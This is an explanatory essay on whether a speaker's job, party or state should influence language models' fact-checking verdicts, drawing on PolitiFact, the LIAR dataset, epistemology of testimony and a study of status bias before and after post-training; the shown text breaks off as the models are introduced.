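# Speaker identity and language models' truth verdicts: whether job title, party or state should count

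## Truth verdicts and the speaker details that models are shown

Fact-checking means deciding whether a public claim is true. Journalists do it for a living, and language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Grok, now do it on request within seconds. A model's *truth verdict* is its judgment of whether a claim is true, given as a label such as "False" or as a probability. A claim often reaches a model with *speaker cues*, which are details about the person who made it, such as their job, party, home state or nationality.

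A model might be given the sentence "Latinos now make up the majority population in Texas" twice, attributed first to a Democratic attorney from Texas and then to a Republican farmer from Iowa. Is it acceptable for the model to answer "False" to one and "Half True" to the other, when the population of Texas is the same both times?

It is hard to see why the speaker's identity should count for this sentence, since a census can settle whether it is true. Some other claims make no sense until one knows who is talking, and where direct evidence is thin, a speaker's record may itself be weak evidence. Whether speaker details do change models' verdicts is a separate question that only experiments can answer. Much of the data used in this research originally came from one American website.

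### PolitiFact's ratings and the LIAR dataset

PolitiFact began in 2007 as an election-year project of a Florida newspaper, now the *Tampa Bay Times*. Its journalists check statements by politicians, pundits and activists, as well as online rumours. *Principles of PolitiFact* (Adair, 2013), written by the site's editor at the time, defines its six ratings roughly as follows.

| Rating | Meaning |
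|---|---|
| True | Accurate, with nothing significant missing |
| Mostly True | Accurate, but needs clarification or more information |
| Half True | Partly accurate, but omits important details or distorts the context |
| Mostly False | Has some truth in it, but ignores facts that would change the impression |
| False | Not accurate |
| Pants on Fire | Not accurate, and ridiculous |

A writer researches the claim and recommends a rating, and a panel of at least three editors decides. The editors know who made the claim, so the ratings that researchers use as the right answers are not blind to the speaker. According to Adair, the editors also consider the point the speaker was trying to make, and they put the burden of proof on the speaker. A claim may therefore get a lower rating if the speaker cannot back it up.

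Wang (2017), in *Liar, Liar Pants on Fire*, took 12,836 short statements from this archive, most of them from 2007 to 2016, and released them as a dataset named LIAR. Researchers use it to train and test classifiers, which are programs that sort texts into categories. LIAR keeps an older name, Barely True, for the fourth rating. It also attaches a set of speaker fields to every statement. Buchholz (2023), in *Assessing the Effectiveness of GPT-3 in Detecting False Political Statements*, reprints the entry for the Texas sentence:

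| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Statement | "Latinos now make up the majority population in Texas." |
| Rating | False |
| Subject | Education, legal issues, population, states |
| Speaker | Roberto Alonzo |
| Job title | Attorney |
| State | Texas |
| Party | Democrat |
| Context | A press release |
| Past record | Five counts of the speaker's ratings, one for each label except True |

At first, the speaker fields barely helped. A program that always guesses the most common label gets 20.8% of LIAR's test statements right. Wang's best classifier that read only the statement, a small neural network, got 27.0% right, and adding all the extra fields raised this to 27.4%, a gain of about five statements in a test set of 1,283. On the separate validation set, the text-only version did better, with 26.0% against 24.7% for the version with all the fields. Adding any single field lowered the test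 result, to 25.8% with the job title, 25.6% with the state, 24.8% with the party and 24.1% with the past record. Wang wrote of "significant improvements" from these fields but gave no significance test for that comparison, and a difference of five statements could easily be due to chance.

Other groups had more success. *Detecting Fake News with Capsule Neural Networks* (Goldani, Momtazi and Safabakhsh, 2020) describes a 2017 classifier by Long and colleagues that did gain accuracy from party, location, job title and past record. Still, the larger gains came from better analysis of the statement itself. *Towards Knowledge-Grounded Natural Language Understanding and Generation* (2024) surveys earlier work, and the best text-only result it lists is 34.5%, from 2020. All these figures are low by today's standards.

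A speaker's past record can give away the answer because, as Wang warns, its counts include the statement that the classifier has to judge. One rating makes little difference to the record of Mitt Romney, the Republican presidential candidate of 2012, which has 19 Pants on Fire, 32 False, 34 Barely True, 58 Half True and 33 Mostly True, or 176 ratings in total. But if a speaker appears in the archive only once, the record reveals the label. A single 1 under False means the answer is False, and zeros in all five counts mean it must be True, the only label without a count. A classifier could learn this pattern without learning anything about the world or the speaker. Wang's remedy is to subtract the current rating from the record before using it. If researchers report a gain from past records without mentioning this subtraction, part of the gain may come from the leaked answer.

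### How fact-checkers choose their claims

Subtraction closes the leak but doesn't fix a deeper problem with how PolitiFact selects statements. In *Towards Reliable Misinformation Mitigation*, Pelrine, Imouza and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4 on LIAR without any of the speaker fields, though they knew that including the past record had raised accuracy considerably in earlier work. They objected that PolitiFact does not choose statements at random, so a model with access to the record may learn patterns in the site's selection that help on this dataset but mislead outside it.

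PolitiFact is open about those habits. When its staff choose statements to check, they consider whether a statement seems misleading or sounds wrong, according to PolitiFact's *The Principles of the Truth-O-Meter*. They also more often check the party in power and people who repeatedly make attention-getting or misleading statements. Smart Politics (2011), a politics site at the University of Minnesota, recalled a 2009 television interview in which Adair said that the staff check a claim if they think the official or talk-show host who made it is wrong.

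A hypothetical example shows how much this can distort a record. A senator makes 1,000 checkable statements in a year, and 50 of them are false. Journalists, who are looking for errors, check 40 of the false statements and 10 of the true ones. In the archive, 80% of this senator's statements are false, but the real figure is 5%. A second senator is equally truthful but attracts less attention, and journalists check five false statements and five true ones, so the archived record is 50% false. A model that learns from the archive will rate the second senator as more truthful, although the records differ only because journalists watched the first senator more closely.

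The same doubt applies to party. Poynter, the journalism institute that now owns PolitiFact, described an analysis that found about 1.4 times as many articles in the archive on Republicans as on Democrats. Republicans also received more false ratings, even after an adjustment for that difference. Republican politicians may have said more false things in those years, or PolitiFact may have chosen statements differently for the two parties. It is impossible to tell which from the archive alone. In a reply to critics, PolitiFact says that its staff look for inaccurate statements and do not care who makes them. That may be a fair answer to a charge of partisanship, but it also confirms that the ratings are difficult to use as a sample of what politicians say.

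LIAR's labels are fairly balanced, which partly hides PolitiFact's skew toward false verdicts. In LIAR-New, a newer set of 1,957 statements that Pelrine and colleagues gathered from PolitiFact, 73% are rated False or Pants on Fire. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) cites a count in which True and Mostly True make up only 11% of PolitiFact's verdicts. It also reports a quite different mix among posts on X that users asked Grok, X's chatbot, to fact-check in January and February 2026. Where Grok gave a clear verdict, it rated 51.4% of the posts true. Grok's verdicts can be wrong, but a second AI system agreed with about four in five of the clear ones in a sample. Even with a generous allowance for error, a model that applied PolitiFact's mix of verdicts to these posts would greatly underestimate how many are true.

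Part of the selection problem remains even when the speaker fields are dropped. Pelrine and colleagues sorted LIAR-New by whether anyone could judge a statement without further context, and marked 449 statements as Impossible. Their example is a claim about what "the senator" said, with no hint of which senator. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 91% on the clear statements to 71% on the Impossible ones, as one would expect. But accuracy rose from 79% to 84% for RoBERTa, an older and much smaller model that they had trained on LIAR. They suspect that RoBERTa was using patterns peculiar to the dataset, which it could have learned only from the wording because it had no speaker fields.

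### Where models give verdicts now, and how good they are

On X, users who doubt a post can reply "@grok is this true?" and get an answer underneath. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, counted about 1.67 million such requests in English to Grok and the rival service Perplexity over eight months of 2025. Each post carries the name of the account that wrote it, and sometimes the name makes the account's politics obvious. Models also draft Community Notes, the corrections that X shows beneath misleading posts. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, evaluated model-written notes on the live platform.

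In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models thousands of PolitiFact claims. Each claim had a "STATEMENT ORIGINATOR" line identifying the speaker, for example Mike Pence, former vice president. The instructions describe this line as an aid to the model. Because every claim included it, the results cannot show how much the speaker's name affected the verdicts.

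DeVerna and colleagues scored the models with macro F1, which ranges from 0 to 1. For each of the six ratings, it combines how often the model is right when it uses that rating with the share of claims with that rating that it finds. It then averages the six results equally. Standard models that relied on memory alone scored between about 0.1 and 0.3. Web search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50. When the researchers supplied summaries of PolitiFact's own articles, the best score was 0.90.

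The high scores overstate how well the models can judge claims for themselves. The summaries ended with PolitiFact's verdict, so a model could copy it, and GPT-4o with search linked to the exact PolitiFact article in 46% of its answers. Looking up a verdict is useful, but it will not help with a claim that nobody has checked. The low scores partly reflect a demanding six-rating scale, on which a model that answers Mostly False where PolitiFact has False gets no credit. They also come from models that date from 2024 and early 2025, several generations ago.

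Wack and Warren report results from a study by Renault, Mosleh and Rand in which three professional fact-checkers rated 188 posts. Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3% of the time. By that measure, the model was about as close to the professionals as they were to one another, so some of what looks like model error must be ordinary disagreement.

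More recent models lean towards judging claims misleading. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) includes a check of GPT-5.4 mini against 2,159 PolitiFact verdicts. The model scored how misleading each claim was, which is close to a truth verdict but not identical, and the researchers set a cut-off for counting a claim as misleading. The model flagged 92% of the False and Mostly False claims, but also 48% of the True and Mostly True ones. The full-sized GPT-5.4 did slightly better.

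Chatbots do better on simple questions of fact. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), the four best chatbots each answered more than 90% of questions about emerging news correctly. Those questions each have one right answer, whereas a PolitiFact rating also depends on what the speaker left out and how much the omission matters. Professionals disagree when judging omissions, and that is probably also when a speaker cue can most easily change a verdict.

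### The terms of the experiments

To test whether a cue changes verdicts, experimenters use a *minimal pair*, two prompts that are identical except for one speaker cue. The Texan attorney and the Iowan farmer do not form a minimal pair because they differ in job, party and state, so a change in verdict could not be attributed to any one of the three. The *flip rate* is the share of claims whose verdict changes within minimal pairs. If the changes tend to favour one group of speakers over another, there is a *directional effect*.

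A *blind condition* shows the model the same claim with no information about the speaker. It provides a baseline for telling whether a gap between the verdicts on a Democrat's and a Republican's claim reflects generosity to one or harshness to the other. It works only for claims that can be checked without knowing who made them. The LIAR statement "I said no to these big bank bailouts", which GPT-4 declined to rate in a test by Pelrine and colleagues, can't be checked without knowing who "I" is.

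Verdicts also change for irrelevant reasons. Models usually choose their words with some randomness, so the same prompt can get "Half True" on one run and "Mostly False" on the next. The *noise floor* is the amount of such change, which experimenters measure by repeating a run or by altering something irrelevant, such as the speaker's star sign. If 6% of verdicts change when the speaker's party is changed, and 6% change when the same prompt is repeated, the experiment has shown no effect of party. Both prompts in a comparison must also go to the same version of a model. With one short prompt, Pelrine and colleagues found that GPT-4's accuracy on LIAR fell from 66.5% to 56.0% between two versions released in the same year.

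A *positive control* guards against the opposite mistake. It is a cue that should change the verdict, so it checks whether the test can detect an effect at all. For example, the claim "I voted against the bill" could be attributed first to a senator who voted against it and then to one who voted for it. If the verdict doesn't change, the model may not be using the speaker line, and we could learn very little from a flip rate near zero for party.

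Finally, some experiments compare a model at two stages of training. A *base model* has learned only to continue text, from a vast amount of writing. *Post-training* turns it into an assistant that answers questions, usually starting with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example chats. If the base model's verdicts already vary with the speaker, the variation probably came from the text it learned from, but if only the assistant's verdicts vary, post-training is the more likely source.

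## When a speaker's identity should count towards a verdict

A minimal pair can show that a speaker cue changed a verdict but not whether the change was a mistake, which depends on how the cue relates to the claim. Some details about a speaker determine what is being claimed, and others are evidence about whether the claim is true. A detail that does neither should not count towards the verdict, because it only allows prejudice to influence it.

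### What a cue can contribute

In *Unequal Verdicts*, Chalehchaleh, Farahbakhsh and Crespi (2026) asked models to judge a statement from LIAR, "For the past year, I was censored and muzzled", giving only the speaker's job title, U.S. Representative. The House has 435 voting members, and the statement could be true of one and false of another, so the job title doesn't establish who "I" is. To judge another of their examples, "Illegal immigration costs state taxpayers over $3 billion every year", a model needs to know the state. The figure might be plausible for California but would be absurd for Wyoming. The job title they supplied, Assembly Member, helps slightly, because only a few states call a chamber of their legislature an Assembly.

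Gaps like these are common. Pelrine and colleagues marked some statements in LIAR-New as Impossible and found another 581 that lacked important context but might still be checkable. Fewer than half of the statements in the dataset were clear enough to judge as they stood. The missing context is often, though not always, who the speaker is.

Writing the missing fact into the claim fixes many of these statements. "Illegal immigration costs California taxpayers over $3 billion every year" names the state, so it can be checked without knowing the speaker. If a cue was useful only for completing the sentence, any influence it still has on the verdict after the rewriting needs a different justification.

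A speaker's identity may justifiably count towards a verdict because the speaker was in a position to know. A nurse's report that a ward had no free beds last night means the same as anyone else's, but a nurse who worked on that ward probably saw the beds. The table gives invented and real examples for the three cues that LIAR attaches to most of its statements.

| Cue | It fixes what the claim says | It is evidence about the claim | It does neither |
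|---|---|---|---|
| Job title | "There was no significant rise in crime", from a statistician or from a mayor | "The ward had no free beds last night", from a nurse who was on duty | "Latinos now make up the majority population in Texas", from an attorney |
| Party | "We have never voted to cut Medicare" | "Our tax bill will add to the deficit", from a politician who supports the bill | "Unemployment fell last month", with the official figures at hand |
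| State | "Our unemployment rate is the lowest in the country" | "The river has flooded Main Street", from a resident | "President Abraham Lincoln tried to arm the slaves" |

The statistician probably means the rise was too small to distinguish from chance, while the mayor probably means it was too small to worry about. Even if both are describing the same numbers, one could be right and the other wrong.

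A cue's relevance is easy to misjudge because it depends on the claim. Nobody learns the ethnic make-up of some 30 million people by living among them, so being Texan is not evidence for a claim about the population of Texas, though it may look like local knowledge. A physician's job is evidence for a claim about a drug's side effects, but hardly any evidence for one about a tax bill. A governor who says that the state budget is balanced has better access to the figures than most people but also more reason to misrepresent them, so the title is a reason both to believe the claim and to doubt it. A blanket rule such as "always use the job title" or "never use the state" will therefore be wrong for some claims.

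### The argument for ignoring the speaker

Suppose the meaning of the claim is already clear. The argument that identity should then make no difference runs as follows:

1. A truth verdict is about a claim and not about the person who made it.
2. Whether a claim is true does not depend on who makes it.
3. Direct evidence about a claim makes information about the speaker redundant.
4. Group averages are unfair to individuals, even when they predict well.

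Therefore a model should give the same verdict whoever is speaking.

Fact-checkers don't entirely accept that a verdict is only about the claim. PolitiFact, for example, puts the burden of proof on the speaker. But this rule combines two judgments, whether the claim is true and whether the speaker supported it. "The senator offered no evidence" criticizes the senator, and the criticism can be fair even if the senator's statement turns out to be true. A model can report both judgments, as long as it doesn't answer "False" when the claim is only unsupported.

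Whoever gives a verdict has limited evidence, and a source's reliability can be part of that evidence even though it doesn't affect the facts. Similarly, the weather doesn't depend on the barometer, but it is still sensible to ask whether the barometer is broken. It is hard to deny that truth doesn't depend on the speaker, but this doesn't prove that a verdict should ignore who is speaking.

So the argument depends heavily on the claim about redundancy. Direct evidence *screens off* the speaker when knowing who spoke adds nothing to that evidence. A census table nearly does this for the Texas sentence. But a model often has no census table, and the evidence it does have may be old, partial or second-hand. The speaker's word may then be some of the best evidence available.

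### The argument that testimony is evidence

People get most of their knowledge from others, so it makes sense to consider who those others are. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, imagines a passer-by who states a sophisticated mathematical proposition. It is reasonable to believe the proposition if the passer-by is a professor of mathematics, and much less reasonable if the passer-by is nine years old. He also imagines a man with his eyes closed who hears someone describe the passing cars, then opens his eyes and sees that the speaker is wearing a blindfold. Considering the speaker is not prejudice in either example, because expertise and access to the facts affect how likely a speaker is to be right.

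Goldman's main concern is a novice who has to choose between two experts who disagree. He suggests five kinds of evidence that the novice might use:

- how each expert argues, and in particular whether one can answer the other's objections
- how many other experts agree with each of them
- credentials, and what other specialists think of the two
- interests and biases
- past track records

On interests, he cites research on new cancer drugs in which 38% of studies with nonprofit funding reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. He considers track records perhaps the best evidence, because anyone can later check some claims that only an expert can assess today. For example, most people cannot work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether it happens.

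The entry on this list closest to party is interests and biases, and a speaker's interests depend on the claim. A Republican senator has a reason to say that a Republican tax bill will cut the deficit, whether or not it will. If the same senator admits that the bill will increase the deficit, that reason is absent, and the party label makes the admission *more* credible. Lawyers call such an admission a statement against interest. A model that used party sensibly would therefore trust members of either party more on some claims and less on others. Trusting everyone in one party less on every claim would need another justification, such as a difference in how often members of the two parties are wrong.

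The number of speakers who agree can also mislead. Goldman shows that a second person's agreement adds nothing if that person is just as likely to agree when the first is wrong as when the first is right. Suppose a congressman repeats 80% of a colleague's statistics, whether they are true or false. Hearing a figure from both is then no better evidence than hearing it from the colleague alone. If he repeated 80% of the true figures and only 40% of the false ones, his agreement would double the odds that a figure is true. Ten politicians reading from one party briefing are closer to the first case, so their agreement adds little.

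There are limits to how far Goldman's advice carries over to fact-checking. His novice can't assess the disputed question directly. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* describes the two available strategies, assessing the issue oneself or assessing the people who testify, and calls the first extremely unpromising for a novice. A model that can search official statistics is not a novice about last month's unemployment rate. It is nearer to being one about a disputed point in virology, or about what happened in a meeting with no minutes. Even where expertise is relevant, Mizrahi, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, objects that experts are vulnerable to much the same cognitive biases as everyone else, so a title on its own may deserve less weight than people give it. (Whether models weigh expertise well is a separate matter for experiments.)

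### When an attack on the speaker is a good argument

Textbooks of logic traditionally treat the *ad hominem*, an argument against the person, as a fallacy. Oaksford and Hahn (2013), in *Why Are We Convinced by the Ad Hominem Argument?*, think that whether it is one depends on what else one knows. In one example, a woman recommends investing in her own company, and a friend warns that she is a sociopath. The warning is relevant because an outsider has no good way to inspect the company and must rely on her word. In another, a doctor advises a patient to stop smoking, and someone objects that the doctor smokes. This objection is poor because there is plenty of evidence, independent of the doctor, that smoking is harmful. In the terms used above, that evidence screens off the doctor's habits, but the outsider has no similar evidence to screen off the company owner's character.

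The theory behind this is Bayesian. It treats belief as a probability and gives a rule for changing it when evidence arrives. The strength of a piece of evidence is its *likelihood ratio*, the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Hahn, Harris and Corner apply this to speakers in *Argument Content and Argument Source* (2009). Suppose a listener thinks a claim is 40% likely to be true and then hears someone assert it. If the speaker is three times as likely to assert it when it is true as when it is false, the probability rises to 67%. If the speaker is equally likely to assert it either way, the probability stays at 40%. If the speaker is a habitual liar who is three times as likely to assert it when it is false, the probability falls to 18%.

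Their model also predicts that the effects of source and content multiply. Better arguments make a large difference when the speaker is reliable but very little when the speaker is unreliable, because an unreliable speaker might produce them regardless of the truth. Two experiments with human participants showed this pattern. In *The Appeal to Expert Opinion*, Harris, Hahn and colleagues (2015) found that people's ratings of appeals to experts also broadly fitted a Bayesian model. These experiments measured how convincing people found an argument, not whether they judged a claim to be true, and they can't show that people are good at telling who is reliable. But they support the view that considering the speaker isn't necessarily a reasoning error.

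### What a base rate does to a verdict

So far the evidence has been about individual speakers, such as a particular nurse or investor. Cues such as party and state usually work through a *base rate*, the share of a group's claims that are false, which gives an estimate before anyone examines the claim itself. One can calculate how much a base rate should matter, and the answer depends on the strength of the other evidence.

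The calculation is easiest with odds. A probability of 60% means odds of 60 to 40, or 1.5 to 1. Bayes' rule then takes a simple form:

odds of false after the evidence = odds of false before it × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio here is the probability of the evidence if the claim is false divided by its probability if the claim is true, so a ratio above one favours "false". Suppose 60% of claims from one group of speakers are false, compared with 40% from another, and the evidence has a likelihood ratio of 9 for both groups. The odds that a claim is false become 1.5 × 9 = 13.5 to 1 for the first group, a probability of 93.1%, and 0.667 × 9 = 6 to 1 for the second, or 85.7%.

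| Evidence that the claim is false | First group | Second group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
| 9 to 1 | 93.1% | 85.7% | 7.4 points |
| 99 to 1 | 99.3% | 98.5% | 0.8 points |

The gap shrinks quickly but never reaches zero, because the odds for the first group remain 2.25 times those for the second however strong the evidence gets. If the model has to answer "True" or "False" and picks whichever is more probable, the group changes the answer only when the evidence is weaker than 3 to 2 in either direction. A base rate therefore affects labels mainly when the model has almost no evidence, and a careful fact-checker would probably decline to give a verdict in those cases.

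Full screening off would close the gap completely. The evidence need only contain whatever made the group informative, and it doesn't have to be overwhelming. Suppose that 80% of claims people take from chain emails are false, compared with 20% of claims they take from official statistics, no matter who repeats them. If the first group takes two thirds of its claims from emails and the second takes one third, with the rest from official statistics, their base rates of false claims are 60% and 40%. Once a model learns that a claim came from a chain email, the probability that it is false is 80% for a speaker from either group. The group adds no further information, because it mattered only as a rough guide to where people got their claims.

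So direct evidence makes the speaker's group redundant only when the evidence settles the claim or explains the difference between the groups. Otherwise the group still carries some information, though often very little. In practice, it helps more to look for better evidence about the claim, since in this example going from 9:1 to 99:1 improves accuracy more than any fact about the speaker's group.

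All this assumes that somebody knows the base rates, and a base rate from an archive of fact-checks such as PolitiFact's may be worse than none. In the data that Chalehchaleh and colleagues used, 57.3% of claims from speakers with explicitly female job titles were false, compared with 43.8% for male titles and 41.4% for neutral ones. These figures don't show that women say more false things. The female titles account for only 110 claims, so a few speakers whom PolitiFact checked often could shift the figure a lot, and many women are in the neutral group, under titles such as "attorney". PolitiFact's selection of claims also distorts the figures.

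Individual records are better evidence than group averages, but errors in them can reinforce themselves. *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) examines how what people say affects how reliable they seem, as well as how their apparent reliability affects whether they are believed. A model that wrongly rated a speaker's claim false, added the rating to the speaker's record and consulted that record next time would become more confident that the speaker was unreliable without having learned anything new. Records are safer if they contain only verdicts reached without consulting the record.

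### Fairness to the speaker

Judging claims by group averages might be unfair even if the averages were exact. Suppose the two groups make equal numbers of claims and there is no other evidence. A model that labelled every claim from the first group false and every claim from the second group true would be right 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. To gain those ten points, it would label every true claim from the first group false, so people in that group could not get a better verdict by being careful about facts.

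Patients who trust a doctor they don't know are relying on the average reliability of doctors. This is reasonable because people have to show that they know some medicine to become doctors, so membership of the group is connected to the patient's question. Goldman makes a related point when he treats credentials as a report from other experts on a person's competence. A speaker's party or home state generally has no such connection with whether a crime statistic is right. The objection that everybody relies on group averages therefore doesn't by itself justify counting party or state.

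The best-known account of how listeners misuse identity comes from the philosopher Miranda Fricker (2007). In what she calls *testimonial injustice*, a listener wrongs a speaker by believing them less than they deserve, out of prejudice about who they are. Her example comes from the screenplay of *The Talented Mr Ripley*. Marge Sherwood suspects that Tom Ripley has murdered her fiancé, and the fiancé's father brushes her off: "Marge, there's female intuition, and then there are facts." Marge is right. By dismissing her, the father wrongs her as someone capable of knowing things and loses information he badly needs.

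Fricker thinks listeners have to use social stereotypes as shortcuts when judging credibility, and that this "may be entirely proper" if the stereotype is sound. Prejudice can give a speaker too much credibility as well as too little, for example when a listener believes someone because of an upper-class accent. A model that gave executives an undeserved benefit of the doubt would be making that error, and people might notice it less readily than an unfair "False".

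Accurate stereotypes pose a harder problem. Smith (2025), in *Accurate Stereotypes and Testimonial Injustice*, discusses a case from the philosopher Katherine Puddifoot. In some societies women are less likely than men to have scientific expertise, often because of discrimination. A listener who knows this gives too little weight to what a female scientist says. Smith argues that the listener has used a correct statistic in the wrong context. The woman's job is much better evidence of her expertise than an average for all women, and ignoring such obvious evidence may itself be a product of prejudice.

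Once the listener knows that she is a scientist, that fact should screen off the average for women in general, so the average no longer counts, much as the speaker's group stopped counting in the chain email example. Screening off resolves many cases, but not those in which a group average is the best evidence available. Luzzi, in *Testimonial Injustice Without Credibility Deficit (or Excess)*, goes further and argues that listeners can commit testimonial injustice even when they give a speaker exactly the credibility the speaker merits. If Luzzi is right, a perfectly calibrated model might still wrong people.

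*From Leniency to Suspicion* (AlDahoul and Zaki, 2026) argues that a language model commits a form of what Fricker calls testimonial injustice when it doubts a claim because of who makes it. This is looser than Fricker's account, in which prejudice involves resisting counter-evidence because of some emotional investment. It is doubtful that models have emotional investments, but experimenters can test whether they resist evidence. If a model is only using a base rate, its gap between groups should shrink as the direct evidence gets stronger, roughly as in the table above. If the gap stayed the same size even with 99 to 1 evidence, that would look much more like prejudice.

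AlDahoul and Zaki also regard some doubt about speakers as legitimate. As a positive control, they use a poster with two earlier posts that fact-checkers rated false, and they expect a working model to doubt that poster more. Unlike a job as a line cook, such a record is at least about the poster's own conduct. AlDahoul and Zaki still warn against using their results to rank people's credibility.

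### Whether moral stakes can change what to believe

Some philosophers, including Rima Basu and Sarah Moss, defend *moral encroachment*, the view that the moral stakes of a belief can affect how much evidence it needs. In a much-discussed case from 1995, the historian John Hope Franklin was hosting a dinner at a Washington club when a woman mistook him for an attendant and asked him to fetch her coat. Franklin was Black, and most of the other Black men at the club were staff. Statistics may have supported her guess, but defenders of moral encroachment say she needed more evidence than that, because the mistake would wrong him.

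A fact-checking model might set a higher bar for "False", giving that answer only when it is at least 90% sure, because a public "False" can damage someone's reputation. This gives speakers some protection from weak evidence, but it doesn't treat the two groups equally. In the worked example, evidence of 9 to 1 that a claim is false makes the model 93.1% sure if the speaker is from the first group, but only 85.7% sure if the speaker is from the second. To reach 90%, it would need evidence of 6 to 1 for the first group and 13.5 to 1 for the second. Equal treatment would mean leaving out the base rate and setting the same bar for the evidence about the claim itself, say 9 to 1, for everyone.

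The opposing view is that accuracy alone should decide what to believe. If 60% of a group's claims are false, then a claim from that group has a 60% probability of being false when nothing else is known about it, and moral considerations cannot change that probability. Critics of moral encroachment such as Georgi Gardiner think ordinary standards of evidence can explain what is wrong with beliefs like the one about Franklin. Morality can still govern what people do with a probability, including whether they publish a verdict.

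A private estimate of how likely a claim is to be false can take account of the speaker's identity if it reliably predicts falsehood. A public label has consequences for a person, so whoever issues it can reasonably insist on evidence about the claim. Courts already do something similar when they tell jurors to disregard a witness's earlier bad character. But in *Discounting testimony with the argument ad hominem*, Bhatia and Oaksford (2015) found that people are very sensitive to whether such information is relevant, and they doubt that jurors can disregard it. It may be easier to withhold the information than to have someone ignore it.

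### Professional and developer standards

The International Fact-Checking Network, part of Poynter, certifies fact-checking organisations that follow its code of principles. Members must apply the same standards of evidence and judgment to equivalent claims regardless of who made them, and must not concentrate unduly on one side. They must also tell readers about the interests of the sources they quote, where those interests might affect the accuracy of the evidence. Under these rules, a person's identity matters when they are a source for the verdict, but not when their own claim is being checked. This distinction is sensible because fact-checkers rely on what their sources tell them, whereas they are supposed to be testing what the speaker said.

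PolitiFact's stated policy of not caring who makes an inaccurate statement fits this code, but its editors still consider who is speaking. An editor needs to know which senator said "I voted against the bill" to check the claim, and can still require the same quality of evidence from every senator.

AI developers have published rules that support the same approach, although most weren't written with fact-checking in mind. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave, models should apply the same criteria to similar cases and shouldn't favour people on demographic grounds unless those grounds are directly relevant to the request. That exception leaves room for a model to consider a speaker's state when the claim is incomplete without it. In November 2025, Anthropic published a test of political even-handedness that compares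 a model's answers to paired requests from opposite political sides. It measures how the model treats users' requests and political positions, so a good score doesn't establish that the model gives a claim the same truth verdict whether a Democrat or a Republican made it.

xAI took a different line with sources in July 2025, when its published instructions for Grok included a direction to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased. This is a discount for a whole group of speakers, set in advance and without regard to any one outlet's record. It applied to viewpoints and not to plain factual reports, but in a post that mixes the two, a model has to decide where the discount stops.

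## Job status: the same post from a line cook and an accountant

PolitiFact rated the claim "Connecticut's take on slot machines is 25 cents on the dollar" false. The claim means the same whether a line cook or an accountant posts it, and neither job gives anyone special knowledge of Connecticut's gambling revenue. AlDahoul and Zaki, of New York University Abu Dhabi, attributed claims like this one to invented posters and measured whether models were more likely to call a claim false when the poster had a lower-status job. They compared models before and after post-training. With one openly published training recipe, models were slightly less likely to call lower-status posters' claims false before post-training and slightly more likely to afterward.

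By lower-status posters they mean service workers and manual labourers. Their higher-status posters are accountants, corporate executives and physicians.

### The claims and the invented posters

The claims came from LIAR-PLUS, an extended version of LIAR. AlDahoul and Zaki counted PolitiFact's True and Mostly True ratings as true, counted False and Pants on Fire as false, and left out the ratings in between. They also left out first-person claims, claims beginning with "Says" and claims that depended on a picture. These exclusions removed most of the statements that make no sense without knowing who is speaking, so a model should rarely need the speaker's job to understand a claim. Leaving out the middle ratings also removed the half-truths, which are probably the claims where a speaker cue could affect the verdict most.

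Each prompt described the model as helping a fact-checking team and gave four worked examples, two true and two false, without describing who posted them. It then described the account, gave the post and ended with the words "Is the claim true or false? Answer:". Without the examples, a base model might continue the text with something other than a verdict.

The account description was either a card with labelled fields, such as "Occupation: Service worker", or a short social media bio, saying for example that the poster is a line cook in Columbus, went to Ohio State and is 46. AlDahoul and Zaki used the bio as their main test because it looks more like a real profile. A program drew details such as age, gender, education, number of followers and any earlier fact-checks at random, but drew job and education together to keep the combinations plausible. The profiles also included the poster's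 star sign, favourite colour, favourite season and pet because these can't bear on whether a post is true. Origin and party varied too; training changed little for origin, and its effect for party differed between models.

### Measuring the job gap

A language model picks its next word by giving every candidate a probability. AlDahoul and Zaki read off these probabilities at the point where the answer would begin. They added up five spellings each of "True" and "False" and calculated

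p = P(False) / (P(True) + P(False))

If a model assigns a probability of 45% to "False" and 30% to "True", with the rest spread over other words, then p is 45/75, or 60%. If changing the job moves p from 60% to 59%, the model still answers "False", so an experimenter who recorded only the answers would miss the change.

They then converted p into *probit* units, which express a probability as a position on the bell curve. A probability of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 97.5% becomes about 1.96. The conversion stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where an almost certain model's probability has little room to change. A change of 0.01 probit is about 0.4 percentage points near 50%, but less than 0.2 points at 90%.

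The *job gap* is the probit score for lower-status posters minus the score for higher-status posters on the same claim. If p is 50.6% for the line cook and 50.0% for the accountant, the gap is about +0.015. A positive gap means more doubt when the lower-status poster makes the claim, and a negative gap means less. To measure the effect of post-training, AlDahoul and Zaki subtract the base model's gap from the finished model's.

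They accepted a model's results only if it passed three checks at every stage they scored. The model had to put at least half of its probability on the answer words. With no account shown, its average score for false claims had to exceed its average for true ones by at least 0.5 probit, a difference they call discernment. It also had to pass the positive control by showing more doubt about the poster with two earlier false posts.

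The last safeguard deals with *training drift*. Post-training changes billions of numbers in a model, so it will slightly change how the model reacts to almost anything in a prompt, star signs included. AlDahoul and Zaki made twelve comparisons in which the correct answer is that nothing should matter, such as two star signs against two others, and measured how much training moved each gap. After subtracting ordinary sampling error, they used the typical size of these movements as a noise floor. A rise in the job gap counted only if

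change − 1.96 × √(standard error² + drift²) > 0

This standard is sensible and stricter than a conventional significance test, which checks only whether the job gap changed. Here the job gap must also change by more than the gaps for pets and colours did.

### Six model families

The main comparison used 1,792 claims and about 17 prompts per claim for each version of each model. It covered six model families, each made up of a base model and the post-trained versions its developer made from it. The numbers in the models' names give their size in billions of parameters, the values that training sets.

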